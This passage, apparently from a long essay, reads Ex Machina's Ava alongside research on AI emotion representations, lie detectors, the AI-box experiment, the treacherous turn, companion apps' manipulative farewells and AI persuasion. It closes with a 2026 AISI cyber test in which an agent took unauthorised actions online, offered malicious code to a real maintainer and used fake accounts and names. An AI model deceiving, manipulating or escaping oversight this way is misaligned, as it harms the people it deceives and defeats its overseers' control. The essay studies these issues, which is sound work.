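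*Whether, Not Which* (2026) applied such methods to emotion in six models. It used texts with explicit emotional vocabulary and clinical vignettes that conveyed an emotion only through the situation. It found evidence of two separable mechanisms. In the early layers, all the models detected whether a text was emotional. In the middle and later layers, they sorted it into one of eight emotions, and this ability varied with model size. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) studied how models produce emotional language. It identified a stable internal pattern for each emotion, traced the components that contribute to it, and adjusted those components to make a model write in a chosen emotional tone.

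These studies show that models contain representations of emotions that influence what they write, but not that the models have those emotions. A novelist needs to understand jealousy to write a jealous husband, but she doesn't need to be jealous herself. Similarly, an investigator who found an "affection" pattern in Ava's gel whenever she told Caleb she wanted to be with him would learn very little about whether she loved him, because she would also need that pattern to feign love well.

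Adjusting the pattern would be more useful. Suppose an investigator could turn down Ava's affection and then ask her to plan the escape. If she stopped looking affectionate but her plan stayed the same, the affection had been controlling only the display. If her earlier plan included Caleb and the new one left him out, it had been controlling her choices, which is much closer to what Frankfurt means by love. Nobody could do this to Ava, and the experiments on language models changed the emotional tone of their writing, which is very different from changing whom they would rescue.

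Work on lie detection comes closer to Caleb's problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and first checked whether the "lying" models in earlier experiments met this definition. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim or learned the sentence as a reflex. In seven existing families of such models, they found limited evidence that the models believed their statements were false.

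They therefore trained 13 new models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. One kind of model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms, but when asked about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny having any information, and does so.

One detector used another language model to judge from this reasoning whether the tested model had lied. The Apollo probe examined the tested model's activations from the statement itself. The Did-You-Lie probe examined them when the model answered yes or no to whether it had just lied. The last detector used 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checked how strongly the model leaned towards either answer, looking for a pattern that indicated lying.

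All the detectors worked fairly well when the researchers instructed models to lie about trivia, and they tended to work better on more capable models. Most did much worse on the trained models. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score about 0.5. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, the unrelated-questions detector from 0.85 to 0.50, and the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.81 to 0.65. The detector that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

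Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may help as one tool among several. The trained models were all variants of two closely related ones, and nobody had trained them to defeat the detectors, as a determined deceiver might learn to do. Researchers also need some way of detecting a model's real belief before they can know it is lying, so they can test the detectors only on lies that someone can already catch. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when they move from one type of lie to another, particularly when nothing in the transcript gives the lie away. If Ava's declaration to Caleb is a lie, it is one of that type.

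Ava may not have been feigning love for Caleb, even if she felt nothing for him a few days later. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to talk it out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They infer that the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was sincere when it gave the wrong name. Similarly, after days of acting as though she loved the one man who could save her, Ava might have believed it until she no longer needed him, in which case even a perfect lie detector would have cleared her.

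So Caleb would have done better to test whether Ava was hiding a plan than whether she lacked feeling for him, and the translation exercise suggests a way to do that without equipment. In that exercise, the model denied knowing the user's gender but used that information in a task that required it. Caleb could have set Ava tasks that required a decision about him, such as working out what the two of them would tell the helicopter pilot, or where they would sleep on the first night. If she had never pictured him outside the house, she might have hesitated or left him out. The test would not have been conclusive, because she is quick enough to have improvised, and she would have passed honestly if she changed her mind only at the last moment. But in the conversations Garland shows, apart from their daydream about a date, Caleb never asks her what happens after the doors open.

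## Was Ava wrong to deceive and abandon Caleb?

Ava shows Caleb an affection she may not feel, and once the doors open, she kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Her defenders tend to start from the fact that Nathan imprisoned her, while her critics tend to start from the fact that Caleb freed her. The deception, the killing and the abandonment need to be judged separately, because an excuse for one may not excuse another.

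Killing Nathan is the easiest of Ava's acts to defend. He had kept her locked up all her life, meant to erase her memory and was trying to force her back into her room. A human prisoner who killed her kidnapper in those circumstances would have a strong claim to self-defence. A killing can be justified even if it is done calmly, though Claremont Review of Books' *Personal Technology* (2015) finds the "silky-smooth calm" of the stabbing creepy.

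### The captive's defence

Garland is on Ava's side. He told Den of Geek that viewers should have empathised with her as "a sentient being who's being treated unreasonably". According to the site, he has more than once called her the film's true protagonist. In 2015 he had told Robinson that the apparent protagonist isn't the real one. The Take's *Is "Ex Machina" Sexist?* quotes him telling Salon, "When she gets out, I'm with her." The Take replies that this depends on whom the viewer sees as the central character, since anyone invested in Caleb may hold a grudge. That is true of sympathy, but Garland's view still needs an argument, because audiences can side with characters without approving of what they do, as they do with the thieves in heist films.

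There is a good defence of Ava's deception. She has done nothing wrong, but Nathan keeps her imprisoned and plans to wipe her mind. She can't appeal to a court, because the law would presumably treat her as his property. Almost nobody knows she exists. Caleb, the one visitor she can ask for help, has signed an agreement not to talk about her and goes home at the end of the week. Feigning love for him was wrong only if she had a better option.

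Ava could have told Caleb that she was a prisoner, that she was afraid of being switched off and that she needed his help, without pretending to want him. He has a conscience and might have agreed. But as Abigail Nussbaum points out in her 2016 review of the film, he watches Nathan humiliate Kyoko and never asks the obvious questions about what is going on in the house. Even after he learns that Kyoko is also an android, he plans to escape only with Ava, who, unlike Kyoko, had told him that she wanted to be with him. Ava couldn't have known how he would treat Kyoko, but his behavior suggests that Ava was right not to rely on his sense of justice alone.

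This defence assumes that Ava is conscious, or at least that someone can wrong her. If she isn't conscious, wiping her memory may be no worse than wiping a phone's, but it is also odd to call her cruel for leaving Caleb trapped.

### Lying to Nathan and lying to Caleb

The philosopher Immanuel Kant notoriously held that someone hiding a friend must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for that friend. Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that Kant's principles are less strict than he thought, at least when someone is dealing with evil.

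Korsgaard begins with Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a policy that one couldn't also will everyone to follow. On her interpretation, a policy fails if it would stop working once everyone adopted it. A false promise to repay a loan fails because if everybody short of cash made such promises, nobody would believe them. Lying to the murderer passes because he has hidden his purpose and assumes that the person who answers the door doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore expect a true answer even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard concludes that a deceiver puts himself in "a morally unprotected position" and that people may lie to him to counter his deception. She adds that people may also lie to resist force when they can't resist it with force.

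Korsgaard's reading would permit most of what Ava hides from Nathan, including the cause of the power cuts, because he holds her by force and lies to nearly everyone. *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, disputes this reading and argues that the Formula of Universal Law does rule out lying. If he is right, Kant's ethics wouldn't justify Ava's lies even to her jailer, though many readers would fault Kant for that rather than her.

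Caleb is a harder case. If every captive feigned love for any visitor who might free her, visitors would soon stop believing captives who said they were in love, and the method would fail. The murderer thinks his situation is secret, but Caleb can see through the glass that Ava is a prisoner. Her policy therefore seems to fail Korsgaard's test unless Caleb has given up his protection by deceiving her.

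Caleb had deceived Ava slightly by asking her friendly questions for three sessions without saying that he was there to judge whether she was conscious. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, in which a philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. She can't show that lying to him would be impermissible, since he is being underhand, but she sees little reason to do it and thinks it better to tell him that you know what he is doing. Ava does nearly that in the second session, when she complains that their conversations are one-sided. Her flirting in the third session could perhaps pass as a response to Caleb's lack of candour. But he tells her his purpose in the fourth, before she says in the fifth that she wants to be with him.

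Caleb also held power over Ava. He could have reported the power cuts, he could watch her from his bedroom, and his verdict might have decided whether she survived. A prisoner could reasonably regard him as one of her captors. Korsgaard holds that the methods of people who use force justify resisting them, whatever their purposes, so Caleb's good intentions wouldn't protect him if he was helping to hold her. That description fits him fairly well on the first day, but not after he has lied to Nathan for her, and even less after he has changed the locks.

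Kant has a stricter principle, the Formula of Humanity, which requires people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard tests this by asking whether the other person could agree to what is being done to him if he knew about it and could stop it. The victim of a deception can't, because once he knows about it he is no longer deceived. Caleb thinks he is helping Ava towards a life with him, but he is helping her leave without him. He might have agreed to that too, since he believed Nathan was about to kill her, but she never let him choose.

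Korsgaard treats this principle as an ideal that people may depart from when living up to it would make them tools of evil. They should still use it to choose the least objectionable method, and they have reason to regret what they did. Ava's method was not the worst available, since most of what she told Caleb about Nathan and her own danger was true. In a note on Plato, Korsgaard asks whether someone may use sex appeal to draw another person's attention to reasons he really has, rather than to distract him from them. Ava does both, since Caleb's attraction to her leads him to take her imprisonment seriously, as he should, but also keeps him from asking what she will do once she is free.

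Necessity is a better defence of Ava's deceit than self-defence. A woman running from a kidnapper may take a stranger's car if she has no other way to escape. But the stranger hasn't attacked her, so she owes him something afterwards, and she certainly shouldn't trap him and leave him to die. Likewise, if desperation justified Ava in using Caleb, she still owed him something for it.

### Leaving him locked in

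By the time Ava leaves, Caleb has sabotaged his employer's house for her, and Nathan has knocked him unconscious for it. Nathan is dead and the way out is open, so she could escape without locking anyone in. Korsgaard notes that injuring people unnecessarily is a separate wrong from coercing them, so a justification for lying to Caleb doesn't extend to trapping him. The Claremont Review of Books compares Ava to an escaping inmate who discards the ladder he used. The comparison is damning because Caleb, locked inside, needs food and water.

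Caleb is behind that door because Ava asked him to stay and he trusted her, so she does more than fail to rescue him. Korsgaard also explains why, on Kant's view, a liar bears more responsibility for what follows than someone who tells the truth. A person who receives an honest request can decide for himself and so shares responsibility for the result, but a liar takes that decision away from him. If Ava had told Caleb that she meant to go alone, he could have arranged his own way out.

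The best defense of Ava is that Caleb was dangerous to her. He knew that she was a machine, and a single phone call from him could have started a search. If she were found, she could have been sent back to the company without a trial. He may also have expected a relationship in return for his help, and she had already spent her whole life under one man's control. Caleb was also willing to lock someone in, since he had planned to leave Nathan that way.

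These are good reasons to leave without Caleb and perhaps to delay him, but they don't justify leaving him to die. Ava could have disabled the phones, wedged the glass door open and gone. Caleb would have been stranded in the remote house, but he would have had food. Or she could have sent someone to fetch him after she had disappeared into the city. Both plans carry some risk for her, but Caleb had just taken a large risk for her and, unlike Nathan, had not imprisoned her.

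Garland doesn't show whether anyone rescues Caleb. Viewers never hear what Ava tells the pilot, so she could conceivably have asked him to come back for Caleb. People would also soon notice that Nathan, the head of the world's largest search engine, was missing. Nussbaum assumes Caleb will probably starve, and although she has little patience with him, she thinks he doesn't deserve it. A viewer who imagines a rescue party will judge Ava less harshly. But she is at least risking his life when she walks away from his shouting, and nothing on screen suggests she arranged help.

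How much Ava is to blame is less clear. She is about a year old at most, and Nathan brought her up. Henke argues in *Ava's body is a good one* (2018) that Nathan wanted a docile sex toy and so gave her working genitals but no morals. Henke also traces Ava's lack of humanity to Blue Book, the search engine her mind is based on, where people communicate without bodies. On this account, Ava did something terrible to Caleb, but Nathan deserves a good part of the blame for making her someone who would do it.

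Ava isn't ignorant of morality, though. An essay in Confluence, a journal at New York University, points to the moment when she asks Caleb whether he is a good person and can tell that he sincerely thinks so. She understands goodness well enough to trouble his conscience with it, and she may have his honest answer in mind when she leaves him. A con artist may also know which of his victims are kind. If Nathan left something out of her, it was probably concern for others rather than moral knowledge, and people disagree about how far a lack of concern excuses anyone.

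### Did Caleb love Ava?

Some viewers feel less sorry for Caleb because they doubt that he loved Ava either. Nathan had apparently designed her face from his searches, and her situation suited his idea of himself. The Claremont Review of Books describes the plot as a fairy tale in which a cruel king imprisons a beautiful damsel, which Caleb can't resist because he gets to be the prince. Gizmodo's *From Metropolis To Ex Machina* also says he can't help seeing a damsel in distress, and treats stories about female robots as warnings against projecting feelings onto something that can't or won't share them. According to Nussbaum, Ava's demure, childish clothes appeal to his "white knight complex". She thinks a more openly sexual Ava would have scared him off, as Kyoko does.

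If love is concern for someone's good for her own sake, as Harry Frankfurt holds, Caleb arguably loved Ava. He believed that erasing her memory would kill her, and he risked a great deal to prevent it. He had changed the locks before she asked him outright for help. Someone who only wanted a beautiful android might have waited for Nathan's next model, which would presumably have had a similar face and no wish to leave.

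On the other hand, Caleb assumes that what is good for Ava includes him. On screen, he asks where she would like to go but not whether she would rather go alone. He also asks Nathan why Ava couldn't have been a grey box, and it is hard to believe that he would cut open his arm and sabotage the building for one. His plan leaves out Kyoko, who has a face and a body but never courts him.

Caleb probably cared about Ava and also enjoyed being the man who would save her. Rescuers often have mixed motives, but he had less chance than most to sort his out because the Ava he knew was partly a performance. If she felt nothing for him, he had the misfortune of loving someone who didn't quite exist, and Nathan and Ava were both responsible for that.

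Caleb's motives affect what he could fairly expect from Ava, but not whether she was justified in leaving him behind a locked door. If he saw her as his reward, she had no duty to go along with it, and even if his love was entirely unselfish, she had no duty to return it. Similarly, if a vain lifeguard pulls a woman out of the sea, she doesn't have to go to dinner with him, but it would still be wrong for her to leave him to drown if he got into trouble.

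### The seductress and the men who made her

Some critics object less to what Ava does than to Garland's decision to have a woman-shaped machine do it. McCallum (2017), in *Sexbots, broken dolls and other artificial women*, describes a long tradition of artificial temptresses, whose creators use them to reinforce or criticise the belief that women's emotions are false and meant to manipulate men. Ava's feigned love can seem to confirm that belief. A 2015 review from In Review Online calls her "a fembot fatale of sorts", with no character beyond her use of sex as a weapon. Natalie Wilson, in *Ex Machina's Failure to Be Radical*, complains that the males are human while the females are sex machines, and calls Ava the antithesis of a feminist cyborg. Flick Filosopher's *Ex Machina movie review* (2015) objects to the dismembered female bodies, which it says are there to titillate viewers even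 if they aren't "real".

In Review Online undersells Ava, who also makes jokes, draws and works out how to overload the generators. The Take quotes a Salon interview in which Garland says Ava escapes by being resourceful in her dealings with people, not through "feminine duplicity". Claremont Review of Books quotes him saying elsewhere that her body is female but her behaviour is genderless, because she is only doing what she must to get out of a glass box. He has a point, since a male prisoner might also charm a lonely visitor. But Garland could have written an escape that didn't need sexuality. In the film, Ava puts on a dress and asks Caleb whether he is attracted to her, and Nathan lists sexuality among the abilities he was testing.

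Other critics think Garland wrote the film that way to expose Nathan and Caleb. Nick Jones, reviewing it in *Science Fiction Film and Television*, accepts that the film equates women with machines, but argues that it does so to criticise both that equation and the men's masculine culture. If he is right, Ava's feigned love is evidence of what the two men want from women. Gizmodo suggests that in one sense the film has no female characters, only two men whose attitudes show in how they treat Ava.

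Several critics draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that gender is something people perform according to social expectations rather than an inner essence. Tallis (2019), in *‘The Grey Box and the Magician’s Assistant’*, treats Ava's femininity as a survival strategy that both men misread. Caleb overestimates how far she conforms to it, and Nathan underestimates what she can do with it. Phan, in *Programming gender*, argues that the film presents gender as a set of instructions that machines can use to manipulate and deceive. For both critics, Ava's courtship shows that femininity can be learned and used, which is nearly the opposite of saying that women are deceitful by nature. Constable (2018), in *Surfaces of Science Fiction*, extends Butler's idea from gender to "humanness". Ava's love for Caleb might then be one part of a larger performance, which she has to keep up in the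 city long after she has left him. Henke also thinks the film goes beyond gender, so she would presumably see the feigned love as a sign of what Ava lacks as a human being rather than of what she is as a woman.

Nussbaum comes closest to reconciling the two sides. She agrees that Ava becomes a femme fatale out of male nightmares, but argues that Nathan and Caleb force her into the part. Their idea of what a woman is is so narrow that it leaves Ava only emotional and sexual manipulation to use against them. This explains why Ava escapes by feigning love without suggesting that women generally do the same. It also strengthens the defence of her deceit, because Nathan has little ground to object when she uses the only means he left her.

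Neither Nathan's nor Caleb's idea of womanhood required Ava to trap Caleb behind a locked door, so those ideas don't help excuse it. Tallis quotes the critic Katherine Cross, who writes that Caleb is left "issuing the soundless screams" that had once come only from Nathan's androids. Viewers may find this reversal satisfying, but Caleb had never locked up an android. He watched the recordings of them and then tried to help one escape.

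The other androids also make it harder to read Ava as a liberated woman. The Claremont Review of Books, which thinks feminist sympathy for her is misdirected, notes how little she seems to care what happens to Kyoko and the rest. Nussbaum, who is far more sympathetic to feminism, is uneasy about the same scenes. Almost all the earlier androids are women of colour. Kyoko, who never speaks, sacrifices herself to help kill Nathan, and Ava then takes skin from an Asian android and walks out as a white woman. Nussbaum isn't sure that Garland noticed the pattern. Andra Keay's *When Turing meets Bechdel test* (2015) complains more generally that films give their machines no life apart from the human characters, though Ava does end the film on a street corner by herself.

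## How is the film used in debate about AI deception, and does the evidence bear it out?

When *Ex Machina* came out, the BFI review linked it to "paranoid concerns" about AI and gave Stephen Hawking's recent warning as an example. Few people then had evidence for or against the film's picture of a machine that manipulates a man's feelings to get what it wants. There is more evidence now that companies sell chatbots as companions and researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds. In 2026, an AI agent also spent 34 hours trying to deceive strangers, although nobody had told it to.

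Writers on AI risk use the film mainly to illustrate two ideas that Garland didn't invent. One is that a clever enough AI could talk its way out of confinement, and the other is that an AI might behave well only until it no longer has to.

### Talking a way out of the box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep such a system in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. He thought an AI far cleverer than they were would persuade them to release it. They answered that they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI in a private text chat for at least two hours, with a sceptic as the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. If the gatekeeper kept refusing, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

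Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July, with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two.

Yudkowsky has kept secret how he won. His rules forbid the players to reveal anything except the result unless both agree, because sceptics who knew what had happened could say that it wouldn't have convinced them. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether he used an argument that would help a real AI or one that works only in a game. A reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so they could at least see how firmly the gatekeeper had made up his mind. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

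The rules Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the second game of his AI-box experiment leave the gatekeeper almost as isolated as Caleb. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, can't consult friends and has to keep talking until the time is up, though he may refuse to release it for any reason or none. If he wants to test something the AI has given him, the AI player makes up the result. Caleb is better off in that respect because he can check some of what Ava tells him about Nathan.

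But Ava has advantages that a human player lacks. The rules don't let the player offer the gatekeeper anything of real value, whereas Ava seems to offer Caleb a life with her. She also has a face designed to suit his tastes, and she will lose her memories if he refuses. A gatekeeper in the game knows that the other player will be fine either way, and giving in costs him only a few dollars.

The gatekeeper who lost one of the later games said he didn't care about the money and wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong outside reason to win, and he still thought confining AIs was worth trying.

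Other players have been more open about their methods. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage advises anyone playing the AI that "emotional trickery is the name of the game", and suspects that good authors have an edge because they can make the gatekeeper sympathise with a character. This is close to what Ava does to Caleb and Garland does to the audience. It doesn't always work, though. After winning as the AI, Tuxedage wanted to know whether that was skill or luck, accepted the two highest bids from new challengers, and lost both games.

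These games are some evidence that people who feel sure they can't be persuaded may be wrong. They are weak evidence about machines, because both players were human and the gatekeepers had volunteered.

Metavert's *Ex Machina* compares Nathan's house to proposals for "AI boxing" and argues that an AI isn't contained if its containment depends on its own cooperation. That is true, but Nathan's containment fails for a slightly different reason. He relies on Caleb to do as he is told, on his own ability to stay sober, and on locks that can be reversed with one evening's programming, not on Ava's cooperation.

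### Good behaviour until the door opens

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI behaving well while it is weak and then stopping once it is strong enough. Suppose developers confine an AI, watch it for a year and plan to release it if it causes no trouble. An AI that shares their aims will behave well, but so will one with aims they would hate, if it understands that good behaviour will get it released. A year of good conduct therefore gives the developers very little evidence about which kind they have. Caleb has the same problem with Ava, who could act tenderly because she loves him or because she needs his help to escape.

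Garland began filming in July 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, so he didn't take Ava's escape from it, but viewers soon connected the two. The AI commentator Azeem saw the film as a pessimistic story in line with Bostrom's warnings that people will struggle to control an AI that can plan, or to know what it would do if it were free. The second warning fits the film very well, since Caleb spends six sessions with Ava and never learns what she will do when the door opens.

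The rest of the comparison is looser. Ava doesn't wait until she is strong. She takes the one opening she gets, and moments later Nathan nearly overpowers her. She also doesn't hide her hostility from Nathan, who built her, and tells him to his face that she hates him. He expects her to manipulate Caleb and has designed the test around it. Bostrom was worried about developers who conclude from good behaviour that a system is safe, but in the film only Caleb makes that mistake, while Nathan, the developer, never asks whether Ava is safe.

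Ava also has a grievance, which the treacherous turn doesn't require. In Bostrom's argument, an AI could deceive even the kindest makers simply because it wanted something they would prevent. But any human prisoner in Ava's position would want to leave, so a viewer could easily conclude that an AI will turn on people only if they mistreat it.

### What commentators take from Ava

Some writers value the film for showing what a dangerous AI might be like to talk to. An InBetweenDrafts essay for the film's tenth anniversary argues that the most dangerous AI is the seductress and confidante who tells people what they want to hear, not the Terminator: "Ava doesn't threaten Caleb with violence. She flatters him." This describes her method well in the third session, when she dresses up for him, but it misses how often she challenges him. She complains about his questions, catches him lying about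 his favourite colour and asks whether he is a good person, and he seems to trust her more because she isn't simply agreeable.

Metavert considers a bleaker interpretation, in which Ava isn't conscious and even her apparent desire for freedom is the product of an optimisation process that has identified escape as a goal. This makes less difference to safety than it might seem, because Caleb is trapped behind the glass door whether Ava longed for the city or merely selected actions that led there. But whether she is conscious would matter a great deal in deciding what Nathan owed her. On a related question, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the film was the best exploration so far of whether a computer could have the powers that make a person matter morally.

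In the 2017 Y Combinator interview, Murray Shanahan, the film's scientific adviser, gave a reason not to treat it as a forecast, though he admires it. He recalled Garland saying that the story takes place ten minutes into the future. Nearly everything in Nathan's house could already exist, but Shanahan thought Garland was right to make exceptions of Ava's body and gel brain, because nobody yet knew how to build anything like her. Language models have since caught up with much of her conversation, but people usually encounter them as text on a screen. Shanahan points out that much of the plot depends on Ava having a body, because Caleb is attracted to her and sympathises with her. Evidence about chatbots therefore tests only part of what Garland imagined.

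### Early cases of attachment

Like Caleb, Blake Lemoine, who declared Google's chatbot LaMDA conscious in 2022, broke his employer's rules on behalf of a machine he believed had feelings. But LaMDA, unlike Ava, was not locked in a building that he could let it out of.

In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose was unsettled and published the conversation. The chatbot had nothing obvious to gain from him, and its declaration may have had no purpose.

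A case from the previous month comes closer to the film. The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI* is a reading of a LessWrong forum post, *How It Feels to Have Your Mind Hacked*. A software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years asked a language model to play Charlotte, an artificial general intelligence that offered the perfect girlfriend experience. He talked to her for days and came to prefer her company to that of almost anyone he knew. She asked him whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment. He replied that he had no access to the model's code, then began planning to rebuild her on a better system.

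The author, who mentions *Ex Machina* several times, had watched it and smiled at people who fall for machines. He later told Charlotte that she had passed his Turing test even though he knew how she worked, and noticed that this was close to a line in the film. He thinks the most powerful scene is when Ava looks at the man who freed her and walks away, because other films spare their audiences with happy endings.

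His infatuation ended when he restarted the chat with the same opening instruction. This time Charlotte talked cheerfully about manipulating her clients, and with some encouragement she announced a plan for AI supremacy. He suspects that the model was producing what people have learned from stories to expect of an AI, rather than revealing its real intentions, and he worries that future systems may learn how to behave from such stories.

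If he is right, a chatbot that begs for its freedom may have learned to do so from films like this one. Ava wants the same thing all week, but Charlotte became a different character when he started again. He had asked the model to play a captive who was also a girlfriend, and it did. Nobody has identified a plan behind the pleading, though he says it might have worked on him if he had been able to let her out.

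The consequences for users can still be serious. The Cognitive Revolution broadcast the post after news that a 14-year-old boy had died by suicide, having chatted extensively with a character on the companion service Character.AI. A lawsuit followed, and in the episode the question of what part the chats played is left to the courts.

### Apps that plead with people to stay

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines manipulation in a way that helps to sort these cases by who benefits. An AI manipulates people when it undermines their reasoning in a way they can't see and the result is likely to favour "the AI, its designers or a third party". Ava's courtship favours Ava herself, but with a commercial companion, the company is the first possible beneficiary to consider.

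De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

They then gathered 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the researchers chose the goodbye at random from a list, although the abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells". After only four exchanges, five of the apps put emotional pressure on the simulated user in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness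 app from a public benefit corporation, never did so.

These five apps earn money from some mix of subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so the companies gain when people stay longer. The audit can't show that anybody at those companies wrote or chose the pleas. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters that its users create, and a model playing a clingy character might produce such pleas without further instruction. But a company can find out what messages its app sends to departing customers and decide whether to allow them. Flourish's results show that an app can let people leave without pleading messages.

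To find out whether the pleas worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. The participants then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. The averages were:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
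| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| It exists solely for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The plea most like Ava's, in which the chatbot says it needs the user, had the smallest effect. The most successful reply just made people curious. Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people went on, while guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations in which someone had replied, about three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

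Neediness might still have worked on Caleb. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt after a single short chat because guilt usually depends on closeness, but Caleb had known Ava for days when she asked for his help, and he had good reason to believe she was in danger. The experiment does suggest that an emotional appeal can change what people do without making them fond of the machine. It can also annoy them. In a further experiment, the manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, so a tactic that keeps users chatting for a few more minutes may lose the company customers.

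Ava pleads with a visitor so that she can leave, whereas companion apps such as Replika send pleading messages to users who are trying to leave. A user who closes Replika wrongs no one, and the app will still be there. With these products, it is more useful to ask who earns money when the conversation continues than whether a pleading machine is a prisoner, which is the question the film prepares viewers to ask.

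### Persuasion without a courtship

Ava needs Caleb to act, not just enjoy her company. The strongest evidence that present systems can get people to act comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion.

In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned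 after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

In the last experiment, people talked either to one of 18 professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, or to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each person could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

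Given these results, a human examiner shouldn't assume that he could hold his own in an argument with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with its own aims might persuade the people who audit it, which is more or less Caleb's job. In their experiments, though, the researchers set the aim. The AI argued for whichever policy they assigned, and the donations went to a charity. The experiments didn't test whether a model would decide for itself to win someone over.

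The AI also won in a very different way from Ava. Its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People found the limited version more human but less persuasive. The human persuaders did no better when they relied mostly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than when they relied on facts. Ava rarely says more than a few sentences at a time. If these findings applied to her, she would have had a better chance of persuading Caleb with long replies full of facts about the treatment of androids.

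These findings probably don't apply directly to Ava. The participants were strangers discussing policy, and the researchers note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Earlier experiments suggest that people quickly grow closer when they confide in each other, which would help Ava because she needs Caleb's loyalty more than his agreement.

The participants were nearly unable to detect falsehood, which does fit Ava's case well. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

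Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, it had no detectable influence on a new decision to give. This should reassure anyone worried about lasting control over people's minds, but it would not have helped Caleb. He needed to believe in Ava for only one evening to change the locks, and once he was locked in, he couldn't change them back.

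### The maintainer who refused

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent did choose for itself to deceive a person. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. To measure their full abilities, it had switched off the developers' filters against malicious activity and given the agents open access to the internet. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

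The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains why those figures should be read cautiously. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, so they weren't 19 separate breaches, and the institute didn't establish that it had tested the two models under the same conditions.

That agent had wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network by planting malicious code in a real open-source project unrelated to the test. The project's maintainer, who approves changes to its code, was a gatekeeper of a kind, though he was deciding whether to accept code, not whether to release the agent. The agent offered him the malicious code along with a genuine repair. It created a second account that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the first, and it wrote to developers under invented names. Thubron adds in *Anthropic AI went rogue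 during a cyber test* that the agent signed one message in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish speaker.

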